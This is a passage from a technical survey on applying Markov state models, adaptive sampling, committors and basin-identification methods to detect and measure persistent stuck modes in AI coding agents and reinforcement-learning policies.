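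A Markov state model can give the wrong travel time even when its data come from the long-run distribution. *Markov state models revisited* gives an example with eight positions in a row, grouped into four pairs, and a walker that is equally likely to step left, step right or stay put. The average time from the first pair to the last is 60 steps, but the four-state model gives 36. The model assumes that walkers are equally often in both positions of each middle pair, but walkers coming from the first pair are more often in the position nearer to it.

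For a coding agent, the most serious hidden difference may be how long it has been stuck. In every stuck state saved from a 50-step run, the agent has been stuck for fewer than 50 steps. If escape gets harder with time, restarting from these states underestimates the escape time. To check this, the tester can take the runs that are still stuck and continue them for several more rounds of 50 steps. If the share that escapes per round falls well below 9.5%, the agent's behaviour depends on how long it has been stuck.

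### Adaptive sampling

*Adaptive sampling* automates the choice of starting points. *Choice of adaptive sampling strategy impacts state discovery* (2018) tests a typical version on simulated landscapes. This version runs five trajectories of 20 steps from the initial state, builds an MSM, ranks the states, starts five more trajectories from the top five states, and repeats this for ten rounds in total. The simplest ranking puts the least-visited states first. A method called FAST also favours states close to a target chosen by the researcher, so it balances exploring new states against making progress towards that target.

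*Extensible and Scalable Adaptive Sampling on Supercomputers* (2019) instead describes a rule that chooses each microstate as a starting point with probability inversely proportional to its number of visits. After the first 200 runs of the coding agent, retry and excuse have about 59 visits each, while plan and act have over 4,900 each, so this rule would start about 99% of the next runs inside the stuck mode. That works well for the second round, but the third should return to starting runs in the working mode, because entries into the stuck mode will then be scarcer than exits. The same paper describes another rule, which uses the eigenvectors of the current MSM to choose starts in groups of states that are poorly explored or poorly connected to the rest. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) also describes AdaptiveBandit, which treats the choice of starting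 point as a trade-off between exploring new states and exploiting known ones.

With real agents, the least-visited microstate may only reflect an unusual ticket. Voelz describes a similar problem in the roundtable, where automatic methods wrongly identified a single stray protein trajectory as an important slow motion. A FAST-like ranking that favours states with consecutive failures would avoid wasting runs on unusual tickets, but it would concentrate runs on retry loops and could miss a mode in which the agent confidently does the wrong thing.

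If a mode is so rare that no ordinary run reaches it, the tester can approach it in stages. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes algorithms that divide the path to a rare event into regions, start short runs in each, and compute the rate from the flow between them. Suppose an agent must pass through 5 and then 10 consecutive failures to reach 20, and one run in a hundred gets from each stage to the next. Then one ordinary run in a million reaches 20 failures. If the tester starts 1,000 ordinary runs, about ten reach 5 failures. The tester saves those ten at that point, restarts each 100 times, and does the same with the runs that reach 10. Multiplying the three estimated fractions gives about one in a million, from 3,000 runs in total.

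This calculation doesn't require the coarse labels to be Markovian, because each stage starts new runs from complete states that earlier runs reached. But the results after each stage depend on only about ten saved states, and the tester has to guess the right measure of progress beforehand.

### What it takes to restart an agent

The tester needs the transcript as it was at the chosen step and a copy of the environment from the same moment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines twelve systems for saving and resuming agents. One common type saves the conversation, the agent's memory and its pending tasks, but not the workspace or the running programs. An agent restored this way may read in its transcript that a test fails, even though the files on disk already contain the fix.

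*RippleCP* (2026) saves the workspace files along with the transcript. Saving takes 4.4 seconds on average and restoring takes 9.7 seconds, so 200 restarts would add about half an hour. It doesn't save running programs or open tool sessions. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids this problem by forbidding background processes, so that everything that persists between turns is on disk. It saves the files and the matching context after every turn, and each restored copy writes its changes to a separate layer, so the copies can't affect one another. The restart is complete only for agents that follow this rule, and an agent that may leave a server running could have different modes.

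Instead of storing copies, researchers can replay the recorded tool calls from the beginning if the tools give the same results each time. Neither method can unsend an email or restore a website that other people have since changed.

Each restart also needs fresh randomness. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) instead saves the original random seed with the conversation and tool state, so that only the simulated user's next message changes. The method generates three alternative messages and continues with the one least similar to the original. With 12 runs per task, it found 16.2 failed runs per 100,000 agent-generated tokens, compared with 13.6 when every run started from the beginning.

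The method is good at finding failures, and disturbing a settled agent may be too. But the method can't measure how often failures happen, because choosing unusual messages changes the transition probabilities. Adaptive sampling changes only the starting points. To estimate an escape time, the tester should use a new seed for each run and leave the user's behaviour unchanged, which is the opposite of what Nakash and colleagues did.

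In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) ran the largest experiment that starts agents partway through a task that had already gone wrong. They collected 4,568 task attempts by ten models and selected 129 moments just after an agent had made a mistake. They then restored each moment and let other models continue from it, producing 5,760 continuations by 12 models. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help, and the best rate with guidance on how to repair the error was 27%.

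These are success rates, and the experiment wasn't designed to estimate escape times. Each model continued only once from each saved point under each level of help, and most of the models always chose their most likely token. A model can also leave a mode without completing the task, or fail the task without being stuck. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be repaired. They demonstrated a repair for 57 errors, proved that 15 couldn't be repaired and left the other 57 undecided. A similar check would be worth including in a study of modes, because it could help a tester distinguish an agent that rarely leaves a mode from one that can no longer leave it.

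Most of the continuations began with another model's history. *SWE-Residual* (2026) likewise starts coding agents in a state that another agent left behind. Starting an agent this way can show what it does in a given situation, but not how often it would reach that situation on its own.

A failed run is not necessarily a good place to look for a stuck state, either. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restarted the model Claude Haiku 4.5 from intermediate points of its failed runs. On one task, this rescued 67% of the failed runs, while only 38% of fresh attempts succeeded. At least some of the failed runs had therefore passed through promising states, and a tester who restarted from those would be measuring the working mode. (On the five tasks chosen in advance for the main comparison, fresh attempts did better than restarts.)

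### Using known long-run probabilities

Chemists can sometimes estimate the rate of an event that none of their simulations contain. Trendelkamp-Schroer and Noé (2016), in *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics*, start from the condition for reversibility. If the long-run probabilities $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are known, it is enough to observe the transition in the faster direction, because

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i}\, p_{ji}$$

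The simplest example has two long-lived states with a short-lived state between them. The process leaves each long-lived state with probability 0.0001 per step, and from the middle state it is equally likely to move to either side. A single run would need about 100 million steps to estimate the probability of the rare transition to within 1%. If the long-run probabilities of the states are already known, about 10,000 very short runs from the middle state give roughly the same precision.

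With many states, the method looks for the transition matrix that best fits the observed counts while satisfying the condition for every pair. Across their examples, Trendelkamp-Schroer and Noé needed between ten and a million times less simulation than a direct approach. For the small molecule alanine dipeptide, they used 70 nanoseconds of simulation in total, including the part used to find the long-run probabilities, to estimate the rate of a transition that takes 43 nanoseconds on average. However, errors in those probabilities carry over to the rates, and more short runs can't remove them.

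Wan and Voelz also got their most accurate timescales for the simulated particle by supplying the correct long-run probabilities. In the roundtable, Voelz explains that this information is so valuable for proteins because simulating both folding and unfolding directly can take a lot of computation. A protein that folds in a microsecond may take 5 milliseconds on average to unfold once.

Chemists can add artificial forces that push a molecule over energy barriers, then correct for them exactly, because the molecule's long-run probabilities follow from its energy. This approach is seldom available for agents, which have no such formula. Raising a language model's sampling temperature may get it out of a loop sooner, but it also changes the long-run distribution in an unknown way. In principle, the tester could correct for this by weighting each run by the probability of its tokens at the normal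 temperature divided by their probability at the raised one. Over thousands of tokens, however, these weights differ so much that a few runs dominate the result. An agent's dynamics may also be irreversible, or the agent may finish its job and have no useful long-run distribution.

One useful exception is an agent with only two modes. In the long run, it must enter the stuck mode as often as it leaves, whether or not its dynamics are reversible. Suppose agents that have worked through a queue of tickets for weeks are stuck 20% of the time, according to their logs. If the escape probability estimated from restarts is 0.002 per step, the entry probability must be $0.002 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.0005$. This estimate, based on 19 escapes, has a standard error of about 23%, compared with 45% for an estimate from five observed entries. The logs must come from the same version of the agent, doing the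 same kind of work.

### Telling modes apart without seeing a crossing

Jones-McCormick's method, *Neural Basin Identification* (NBI), can separate two modes even if no run ever moves between them. It relies on the definition of a basin as a set of states that runs rarely leave and within which they mix quickly. NBI runs the process many times from each of two starting states and compares the final states after $t^*$ steps. It is easy to tell which start each final state came from if the starts are in different basins, but impossible if they are in the same basin, because mixing has by then removed the effect of the starting state.

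The theorem behind the method puts bounds on this. Here $\delta$ and $T$ are the escape probability and the time limit from the definition of a basin, and $t^*$ is shorter than $T$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest remaining difference at time $t^*$ between the distribution of runs still in the basin and their common quasi-stationary distribution. A classifier sees one final state and guesses which of two equally likely starts it came from. For the best possible classifier, the probability of error $R$ satisfies

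$$R \ge (1-\delta)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right) \quad \text{if both starts are in the same core,}$$

$$R \le \delta \quad \text{if they are in the cores of different basins.}$$

To prove this, first suppose that both starts are in the same core. A run then stays in the basin with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the two distributions of final states differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so even the best guess about which start the run came from is wrong with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. If the starts are in different basins, we can guess the start whose basin the run ended in. This guess is wrong only if the run left its original basin, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, so the best classifier is also wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

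For the four-state agent, with $t^*$ = 10 steps and $T$ = 50 steps, $\delta$ is 0.095 and $\varepsilon$ is practically zero. The theorem then gives an error of at least 45% for two starting states in the same mode and at most 9.5% for two in different modes. The actual errors are almost exactly 50% for plan and act (same mode) and 1.2% for plan and retry (different modes). A hundred 10-step runs from each state would be more than enough to distinguish these cases, even if no run changed mode.

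NBI has two stages. In the discovery stage, it starts runs at random points and takes each endpoint as a candidate for a basin. In the refinement stage, it simulates many short runs from each candidate and trains a neural network to tell from a run's final state which candidate it started from. It merges two candidates if the network's error on runs not used for training is above a chosen threshold. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, so Jones-McCormick trains one network for all pairs instead of one per pair. This network takes two final states and predicts whether they came from the same candidate. It can also assign new states to basins after training.

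Jones-McCormick tested NBI on a particle moving at random in three landscapes. One has two nested rings, another has separate round clusters, and the third has basins that wind around each other in a helix. Each landscape has two or three dimensions, and a second version adds noise dimensions to bring the total to 100. The comparison includes a VAMPnet, HDBSCAN (which groups points connected through dense regions), and an MSM built with TICA, k-means and PCCA+. The table shows average agreement with the true basins over ten repetitions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

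| Landscape | Dimensions | NBI | MSM | VAMPnet | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Two rings | 100 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Round clusters | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Round clusters | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Helix | 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Helix | 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HDBSCAN fails in 100 dimensions because noise dominates the distances between points. The MSM also relies on distances, and does well there only where distance happens to separate the basins. As Jones-McCormick acknowledges, the comparison puts the MSM and the VAMPnet at a disadvantage, because both learn which changes are slow from examples of those changes, and here the particle rarely or never changed basin. Both were given the correct number of basins, though, and NBI wasn't.

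NBI can fail completely. In a further test with two basins in 200 dimensions, it was nearly perfect in nine of ten repetitions but found only one basin in the tenth, so its average of 0.88 was hardly better than the MSM's 0.86.

The test on alanine dipeptide is the most relevant to agents. Jones-McCormick started with 20 candidates. When the network was given only the two angles that describe the molecule's slow changes, NBI merged the candidates into two basins. When it was given all 66 coordinates of the same trajectories, NBI kept 16 basins. The runs no longer depended on their starting angles, but they still depended on some other details of their starting positions. The molecule also changed basin fairly often during the runs, so the test didn't meet the theorem's conditions well.

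Using an agent's full state would cause far worse over-splitting, because the transcript contains the ticket and everything the agent has done. A classifier could always tell two starts apart, so every candidate would count as a separate mode. The tester would have to give the network only features of recent behaviour, or compare candidates from the same ticket with the early transcript hidden. Too few features cause the opposite error. For example, a network that receives only whether the agent's last step was a tool call can't separate the coding agent's two modes, since both use tools half of the time. NBI therefore still requires a choice of features, even though it doesn't require dividing the states into clusters.

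NBI also doesn't estimate escape times. It doesn't distinguish a permanent trap from a mode that lasts 500 steps if runs rarely leave either within $t^*$. A tester could use NBI to find the modes, then start longer runs in each one and count escapes. Both steps need an agent that can restart from saved states. Jones-McCormick reports no tests on trained agents and mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible future application.

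### Modes that no run has reached

All of these methods need at least one starting point inside the mode, and random starts can miss some modes. With 100 random starts, NBI's discovery stage found on average 25.1 of 26 basins in one test and 37.2 of 42 in another. If all the basins were equally easy to reach, 100 starts would find about 25.5 and 38.2, so chance explains most of the shortfall. Jones-McCormick notes that the difficulty of finding every basin can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and doesn't try to solve that problem.

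Testers can still put an upper limit on their estimate of how often an agent enters an unseen mode. If none of 200 independent runs enters the mode, the chance of entering it per run is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The agent could still enter it in up to 15,000 of a million similar jobs. The limit applies only to jobs that are like the tested ones and at most as long, and the runs don't show how long the agent would stay in the mode. Runs that start from situations in user reports, or from the failures of other agents, can reach modes that the tester's own runs miss, but they can't show that no others exist.

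## Measuring what a mode costs and whether it is undesired

The four-state coding agent is doing its job in its most persistent mode, so how long a mode lasts doesn't show whether anything is wrong. An evaluator has to read what the agent does in each mode to decide which modes are undesired, then work out how much harm those modes do.

### Labelling the modes

The evaluator draws steps at random from each mode and reads each one with the steps around it. Choosing the clearest examples instead would make a mode look more uniform than it is. The samples should come from many runs and tickets, because fifty steps from one stuck run show only one episode.

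Readers then score each sample against a standard written beforehand, ideally without knowing which mode the sample came from. For a coding agent, the standard might be that a sample is undesired if the agent continues with an approach despite having evidence that it isn't working. Repetition alone is a poor standard because an agent can have a good reason to repeat itself, such as checking every minute whether a build has finished.

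An agent can also work busily from a false assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those (63% of all failed runs) no agent acted on it. A reader who looks only for repetition could easily mistake some of these runs for ordinary work.

If half of a mode's samples are fine and half are not, the mode mixes two behaviours, and the researcher needs better features to separate them. If the scores mostly agree, the researcher applies the same states and labels to new runs and has readers score a fresh sample.

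In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a related kind of label by hand. Their program searches the source code of agents for loops that nothing reliably stops. It flagged 74 cases in 6,549 projects, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them, or 92% (95% interval about 83% to 97%).

Checking only flagged cases can't reveal the ones the label misses, so the evaluator should also read samples from the supposedly good working mode. If 100 sampled steps contain nothing undesired, up to about 3% of the mode's steps could still be undesired.

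### Counting the stuck steps in a run

Suppose the coding agent now has a single task, which it finishes with probability 0.02 at each step in plan or act. It enters and leaves the stuck mode with the same probabilities as before. Both states in a mode have the same probability of leaving it, so we can treat each mode as one state.

| From | to working mode | to stuck mode | to finished |
|---|---|---|---|
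| working mode | 0.9795 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| stuck mode | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0 |

A run gets stuck before it finishes with probability $0.0005/0.0205$, or 2.4%. As with the absorbing chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the average number of steps in each mode comes from $(I - Q)^{-1}$, where $Q$ is the table without its last column. This *fundamental matrix* adds up the probabilities of being in each mode after 0, 1, 2 and more steps:

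$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 12.5 \\ 50 & 512.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is for runs that start in the working mode. These runs average 50 working steps and 12.5 stuck steps, so a fifth of all their steps are stuck. But more than 97% of them have no stuck steps, and the rest average 512.5.

If $f$, $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of finishing, getting stuck and escaping, the average number of stuck steps is

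$$\frac{a}{f\,b} = \frac{0.0005}{0.02 \times 0.002} = 12.5$$

Doubling the escape probability to 0.004 halves this to 6.25. Halving the probability of getting stuck has the same effect, so a developer can choose whichever is easier.

A third option is to have the harness end any run after 50 stuck steps in a row. This leaves only about 1.2 stuck steps per run, but 2.2% of runs now end before completing a task they would eventually have finished. The change is an improvement only if wasting several hundred steps is worse than leaving a task unfinished.

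### First-passage times and committors

The *mean first-passage time* is the average time a process takes to reach a target set $B$ for the first time. For a Markov chain, it satisfies

$$m_i = \tau + \sum_j p_{ij}\, m_j \quad \text{outside } B, \qquad m_i = 0 \quad \text{inside } B$$

because the process spends one lag time $\tau$ on its next move and then has the remaining time from wherever it lands. If the target is "finished", the answers are the row sums of $N$. A run takes 62.5 steps on average from the working mode and 562.5 from the stuck mode. If the target is the working mode, the time from the stuck mode is the escape time of 500 steps.

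The mean time until a run gets stuck is infinite, because most runs finish without ever getting stuck. The *committor* is more useful here. It is the probability $q_i$ that the process reaches set $B$ before set $A$ when it starts from state $i$. It equals 1 in $B$ and 0 in $A$, and everywhere else it is the average of its values one step later:

$$q_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, q_j$$

With "stuck" as $B$ and "finished" as $A$, the committor from the working mode is the 2.4% found above.

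Committors can also help a developer decide when the harness should intervene. Suppose an agent enters its stuck mode after three failures in a row. After one failure it fails again with probability 0.1, and after two with probability 0.5. Otherwise it returns to normal work. The chance of getting stuck before returning to work is 5% after one failure and 50% after two, so intervening would be unnecessary 19 times out of 20 after the first failure and half of the time after the second.

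*The prediction of extreme uncertainty-production events in three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) describes a simple way to compute a committor from an estimated matrix. The method changes the rows for $A$ and $B$ so that each of their states leads only to itself. The process can then enter either set but not leave it.

This can go wrong at lags longer than one step. Suppose an agent deletes a file at one step in 1,000, at random, and then carries on. A matrix with a lag of 10 counts a deletion only if it happens on the last of the ten steps, so it gives a mean time to the first deletion of 10,000 steps. The fix is to stop each recorded run at its first deletion before counting transitions. In the roundtable of Zuckerman and colleagues, Dinner and Weare say that failing to do this was one of the main reasons early committor estimates from MSMs were so uncertain. They report that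 with this correction and more flexible functions than discrete states, researchers can compute committors to within 10% of reference values. The corrected method is suitable for agents because it doesn't require reversibility.

Both sets of equations also assume that the states are Markovian. *Markov state models revisited* gives exact formulas for the error when they are not. An error in one transition probability matters more if the process visits that state often and if the two destinations have very different futures. For example, if the estimated chance of getting stuck is 0.0006 instead of 0.0005, the predicted length of a run is wrong by

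$$50 \text{ visits} \times 0.0001 \times (562.5 - 62.5) = 2.5 \text{ steps}$$

Plan and act have the same expected time left, so an error of the same size in the chance of moving from plan to act has no effect if an opposite change in the chance of staying in plan offsets it.

### Routes, harm and uncertainty

The fundamental matrix also shows how runs get into a mode. The average number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$ per run is the average number of visits to $i$ times $p_{ij}$. If most entries into the stuck mode follow a timeout in one tool, fixing that tool may help more than retraining the model.

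For longer routes, *transition path theory* covers only the stretches in which a process leaves one set of states and reaches another without going back. *Transition path theory insights into hurricane rapid intensification* (2026) computes how much time the process spends in each state during these stretches, and interprets states with much larger values than their neighbours as bottlenecks. For an agent, a bottleneck might be the state in which it has read a truncated error log.

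The evaluator assigns a harm value $h_j$ to each step in mode $j$. The expected harm per run is $\sum_j N_{sj} h_j$, where $N_{sj}$ is the expected number of steps in mode $j$ for a run that starts in mode $s$. Rerunning a test wastes only a step, but resending a payment does new damage each time. Hou and colleagues list repeated external side effects among the consequences of endless loops. Some harm happens only on entering the mode, such as deleting a database, and should be counted once per entry rather than at every step.

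The table shows a report for the coding agent, assuming the same 5 entries and 19 escapes as in the two earlier batches of 200 short runs. A stuck step costs \$0.05. The intervals do not include the smaller uncertainty in the finishing rate.

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run gets stuck | 2.4% | 0.8% to 5.7% |
| Mean escape time | 500 steps | 320 to 830 steps |
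| Share of steps that are stuck | 20% | 9% to 40% |
| Entries that come from act | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Exits that leave from retry | 10 of 19 | 29% to 76% |
| Cost of stuck steps per run | \$0.63 | \$0.23 to \$1.70 |

Five entries into the mode give almost no information about how the agent gets there, and having so few causes most of the uncertainty about the mode's harm. With real data, the tester can recompute every row in each bootstrap sample, and should include disagreement between readers in the uncertainty if the harm depends on their scores.

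### Overloaded servers

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyses retry storms in computer servers in this way. In its main example, the server can handle 10 requests per second and 9.5 arrive. Clients resend a request after 9 seconds without an answer, up to three times. In a simulation, arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then fell back to 9.5. The queue still hadn't emptied 600 seconds later.

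The state of their Markov chain is the number of requests in the system and the number of timed-out requests waiting to be resent. The server's design determines the rates of change. For example, a new request is more likely to time out when the queue is longer. The chain leaves out the history of each request, so its first predictions differed from the simulator's. To correct this, Alvaro and colleagues ran 100 simulations from an empty queue and 100 from a full one, then adjusted two parameters until the chain matched the average results. The arrival rate changed from 9.5 to 9.43 per second and the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds.

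Their chain runs in continuous time, so a slow change has an eigenvalue near 0 instead of near 1. At 9.5 arrivals per second, the second eigenvalue is close to 0, which indicates that an overload will last. At 8 per second it is far from 0, so limiting arrivals to that rate should clear the queue quickly, and a simulated run confirmed this. For two linked servers, the chain gave a relaxation time of about $10^7$ seconds, or nearly four months, which would be hard to check by direct testing.

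These tests compare the chain with a simulator. A relaxation time is also not the same as the time to recover from an overload. Alvaro and colleagues compute recovery times directly as well, but the equations become numerically unstable for the settings in which overloads last. They still report using the method to find and reproduce such failures in industrial systems within hours rather than weeks.

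Their results also show a kind of failure that eigenvalues can't detect. The example server has two persistent modes only when about 9 to 10.5 requests arrive per second. Above that range it is always overloaded, so it has no slow switching between modes. Similarly, an agent that does every task badly may have just one mode, and someone would have to read or score its work to find the problem.

Like Alvaro and colleagues, an evaluator of agents can start short runs in both modes and predict the effect of a fix before testing it. The rest of their method is harder to apply to agents. They knew which two numbers to track and had formulas for the rates, whereas an evaluator has to find an agent's states and estimate its probabilities from logs. Their definition of metastability doesn't classify modes as good or bad either, but an overloaded server is easy to recognise because it does little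 useful work. Limiting arrivals changes one known rate, while telling a language model to stop retrying may also change how it plans and edits. A prediction that assumes only the escape probability changes therefore needs checking with new runs.

### Simpler methods

The easiest alternative is to count repeated actions. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. This takes a few lines of code and needs no clustering or lag time. Runs with loops also tend to fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with loops and 12% of those without.

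That difference doesn't measure the loops' effect, because hard tasks may cause both loops and failures. Chen and colleagues' training method gives a better idea of the effect by teaching a model to prefer the action that later got it out of a loop. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the training reduced the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the loops mostly wasted steps. For the larger Qwen3-32B, fewer loops came with a rise in success from 37.7% to 44.8%.

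Counts of repeated calls depend on the exact rule. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires three identical calls in a row, which it found in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. Both rules would miss an agent that changes a timeout slightly before each retry, and could flag one that is only waiting for a build.

A low count doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, either. *TIDE* (2026) measures the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle it has just completed. In the game FrozenLake, this share was 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 12% of the tasks, and 37.7% for Qwen3-30B, which solved 61%.

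Blocking repeats can also hide a mode without ending it. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

Reading whole runs can reveal what counts and transition matrices can't, such as the false assumption that led to a failure. It is also the only one of these methods that can catch a serious mistake the agent makes only once. But it is slow for rare modes. In the task example, 100 complete runs contain only two or three stuck episodes on average. Readers can use a fitted model to find those episodes, and similar ones that don't involve exact repeats.

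If the evaluator already knows which mode matters and can recognise it in a log, an MSM may be unnecessary. The evaluator can simply time the episodes and plot the fraction still stuck after each number of steps, using standard survival analysis to account for runs that were cut off. This method doesn't assume a constant chance of escape, but it needs some runs long enough to follow the episodes. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that eventually leaves its loops while solving a mechanical puzzle, but often uses up its allowed steps first.

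An MSM adds information when the modes are unknown, when there are several modes with different routes between them, or when no single run is long enough to include both entering and leaving a mode. It can also predict how much changing one probability would save, as in the task example. These predictions depend on the model passing its tests at the relevant timescale.

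## Evidence from reinforcement-learning policies

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are easier to study than language-model agents because they have no growing transcript and many run in simulators that researchers can start from any state. For the smallest policies, a program can list every mode without estimating anything.

### Every attractor on a small grid

Dash trained grid-walking policies in five settings with 20 random seeds each, mostly on open 8 × 8 grids and also on a 12 × 12 grid and an 8 × 8 grid with a narrow passage. For a given goal, a small neural network assigns every square a value, and the policy chooses the move that leads to the square with the highest value. Every square therefore has exactly one successor, and the policies are small enough for a program to find every attractor and its basin by following the successors.

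Policies trained in the same way but with different seeds varied greatly in how often they reached the goal. In the main setting, they succeeded on between 26% and 67% of start–goal pairs. Success during training predicted test success poorly. One policy succeeded in 49% of its last 100 training episodes but in only 26% of the tests.

The basins show where the agent ended up when it missed the goal. One policy reached one goal from every square, but when Dash moved the goal to a diagonally adjacent square, most squares led to a loop elsewhere. Dash examined 7,760 combinations of policy and goal. In 54% of them, at least half of the squares led to a single wrong attractor, and the agent reached the goal from only 7% of starting squares on average. In another 25%, the grid was divided into several smaller basins. These figures include a training method that did much worse than the main one,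 and each policy had only 500 training episodes, so they don't show how common such failures are in well-trained policies.

Dash also found a quick way to flag failing goals, defined as those the agent reached from fewer than a quarter of the starting squares. The method uses *local goal support*, the share of a goal's neighbouring squares from which the policy steps onto the goal. If this share is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other square. Dash flagged every goal with support of one half or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the flagged goals were failing (the rule's precision), and the rule flagged 92.9% of all failing goals (its recall).

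The rule checks at most four squares per goal, but it doesn't show where the agent goes when it fails to reach the goal. It also misses failures where the goal is easy to enter from adjacent squares but distant squares lead to another attractor. Between 1% and 11% of the goals with full support still failed, depending on the setting.

### What changes when chance enters

Dash switched off random exploration for the tests. If the agent had kept making a random move 5% of the time, as it did late in training, it could have escaped when stuck pushing against a wall at the edge of the grid. It would have left its square with probability $0.05 \times 3/4 = 0.0375$ per step, or after about 27 steps on average. But it might soon have returned, and in 54% of 16-step tests starting there it would never have moved.

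With this exploration, no wrong attractor is permanent, and every run on the open grid eventually reaches the goal. The basins also lose their sharp borders, because an agent that starts between two attractors may end up in either. The researcher therefore needs transition probabilities and escape times instead of a list of successors. For 64 squares with known probabilities, the researcher could still calculate these exactly. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the researcher has to approximate its states.

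### How long a walking robot stays up

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, come closest to building a Markov state model of a trained policy. Their simulated two-legged robot walks on flat ground while random pushes hit its torso. They describe its state with 13 numbers, recorded each time the left foot lands.

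They start from one such state and simulate the next gait cycle (two footsteps) once for every possible push. If the result is far enough from all the states found so far, it becomes a new state. They repeat this until no new states appear, and add a "fallen" state that the robot never leaves. The probabilities of the pushes then give the transition matrix.

The mean time to a fall is the escape time from the quasi-stationary distribution of walking, $1/(1-\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. With a 60% chance of a strong push in each cycle, a policy trained without pushes falls after about 32 cycles on average, while a policy trained with pushes falls after about 10,467.

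The matrix can also predict the effect of mixing different pushes. According to the model, the second policy never falls if every push is 600 newtons forwards or if every push is 600 newtons backwards, but it falls after 32,260 cycles on average if both kinds occur. Testing each kind separately would not have revealed this failure.

Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked such a prediction for a one-legged hopping robot. Their most detailed matrix gave a mean of 110.2 hops before a fall, but the average over 2,500 simulated runs was 85. The standard error of that average is about 1.6 hops, so the difference isn't due to chance. The estimate was still improving as they made the states smaller, but this also increased the number of states. They kept that number manageable by training the robot to stay within a compact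 set of movements, which at one resolution cut the average number of states from 2,133 to 297.

In both studies, the researchers knew beforehand that the mode was walking and that it ended in a fall. A robot that shuffled on the spot for thousands of cycles would still score well on time to a fall. A second persistent gait would produce a third eigenvalue near 1, but Talele and Byl state that their formula requires the third eigenvalue to be much further from 1 than the second. They could have searched the same matrix for more modes, but that wasn't their aim. Their method also needs a list of possible pushes and a simulator that can start from any state, whereas a standard Markov state model needs only recorded runs.

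### Finding attractors in continuous states

*Morse Graphs* (2022) extends successor-following to robots with continuous states. The method divides the state space into cells, simulates short runs from each cell, and draws an arrow from that cell to every cell the runs reach. Cells that can all reach one another form a group, and a group with no arrows leading out contains an attractor. The researcher doesn't have to know beforehand where the attractors are.

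The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, trained a neural network to compress the robot's state and divided the compressed space into cells instead. They compressed a simulated humanoid's 67-dimensional state to two dimensions and found two attractors, one for the desired behaviour and one for an undesired behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can locate a trained policy's failure mode from recorded runs. But they simplified the graph to one desired and one undesired outcome, so it wouldn't distinguish between several kinds of failure. They also used labels on the final states to decide which outcome was desired.

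Both methods assume that the robot's motion has no randomness. The arrows show which moves are possible but not how likely they are, so the graph can't provide an escape time. If noise could carry the robot from one attractor to the other and back, a complete graph would put both in the same group, however rare the crossings were.

### Clustering what a policy does

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) builds a transition model from recorded play. Trained networks played the Atari games Breakout, Pacman and Seaquest, and the researchers saved the networks' activations at 120,000 moments per game. They reduced each set of activations to two coordinates, added the network's estimate of future reward, and grouped the moments into 15 to 25 clusters using a version of k-means that also considers neighbouring moments. Then they counted the transitions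 between clusters.

They looked for clusters that the agent stays in for a while and seldom leaves, which is close to the definition of a metastable set. They ignored very short visits to a cluster and removed transitions with probability below 0.1, which makes the graph easier to read but could delete the rare transition into a stuck mode. They don't claim that the model is Markovian, and they judged it mainly by how well it reproduced the network's reward estimates. They proposed using it to predict when the agent will play badly, so that a human expert can take over.

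*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) groups trajectories by the policy's internal activations. One policy drives a car that must build up energy to climb a hill. The study examines starts where the car has barely enough energy, so a single mistake sends it back to the opposite hill. It then uses the results to improve the policy. Clusters can therefore help a developer find a fault, but they don't show how long the fault lasts.

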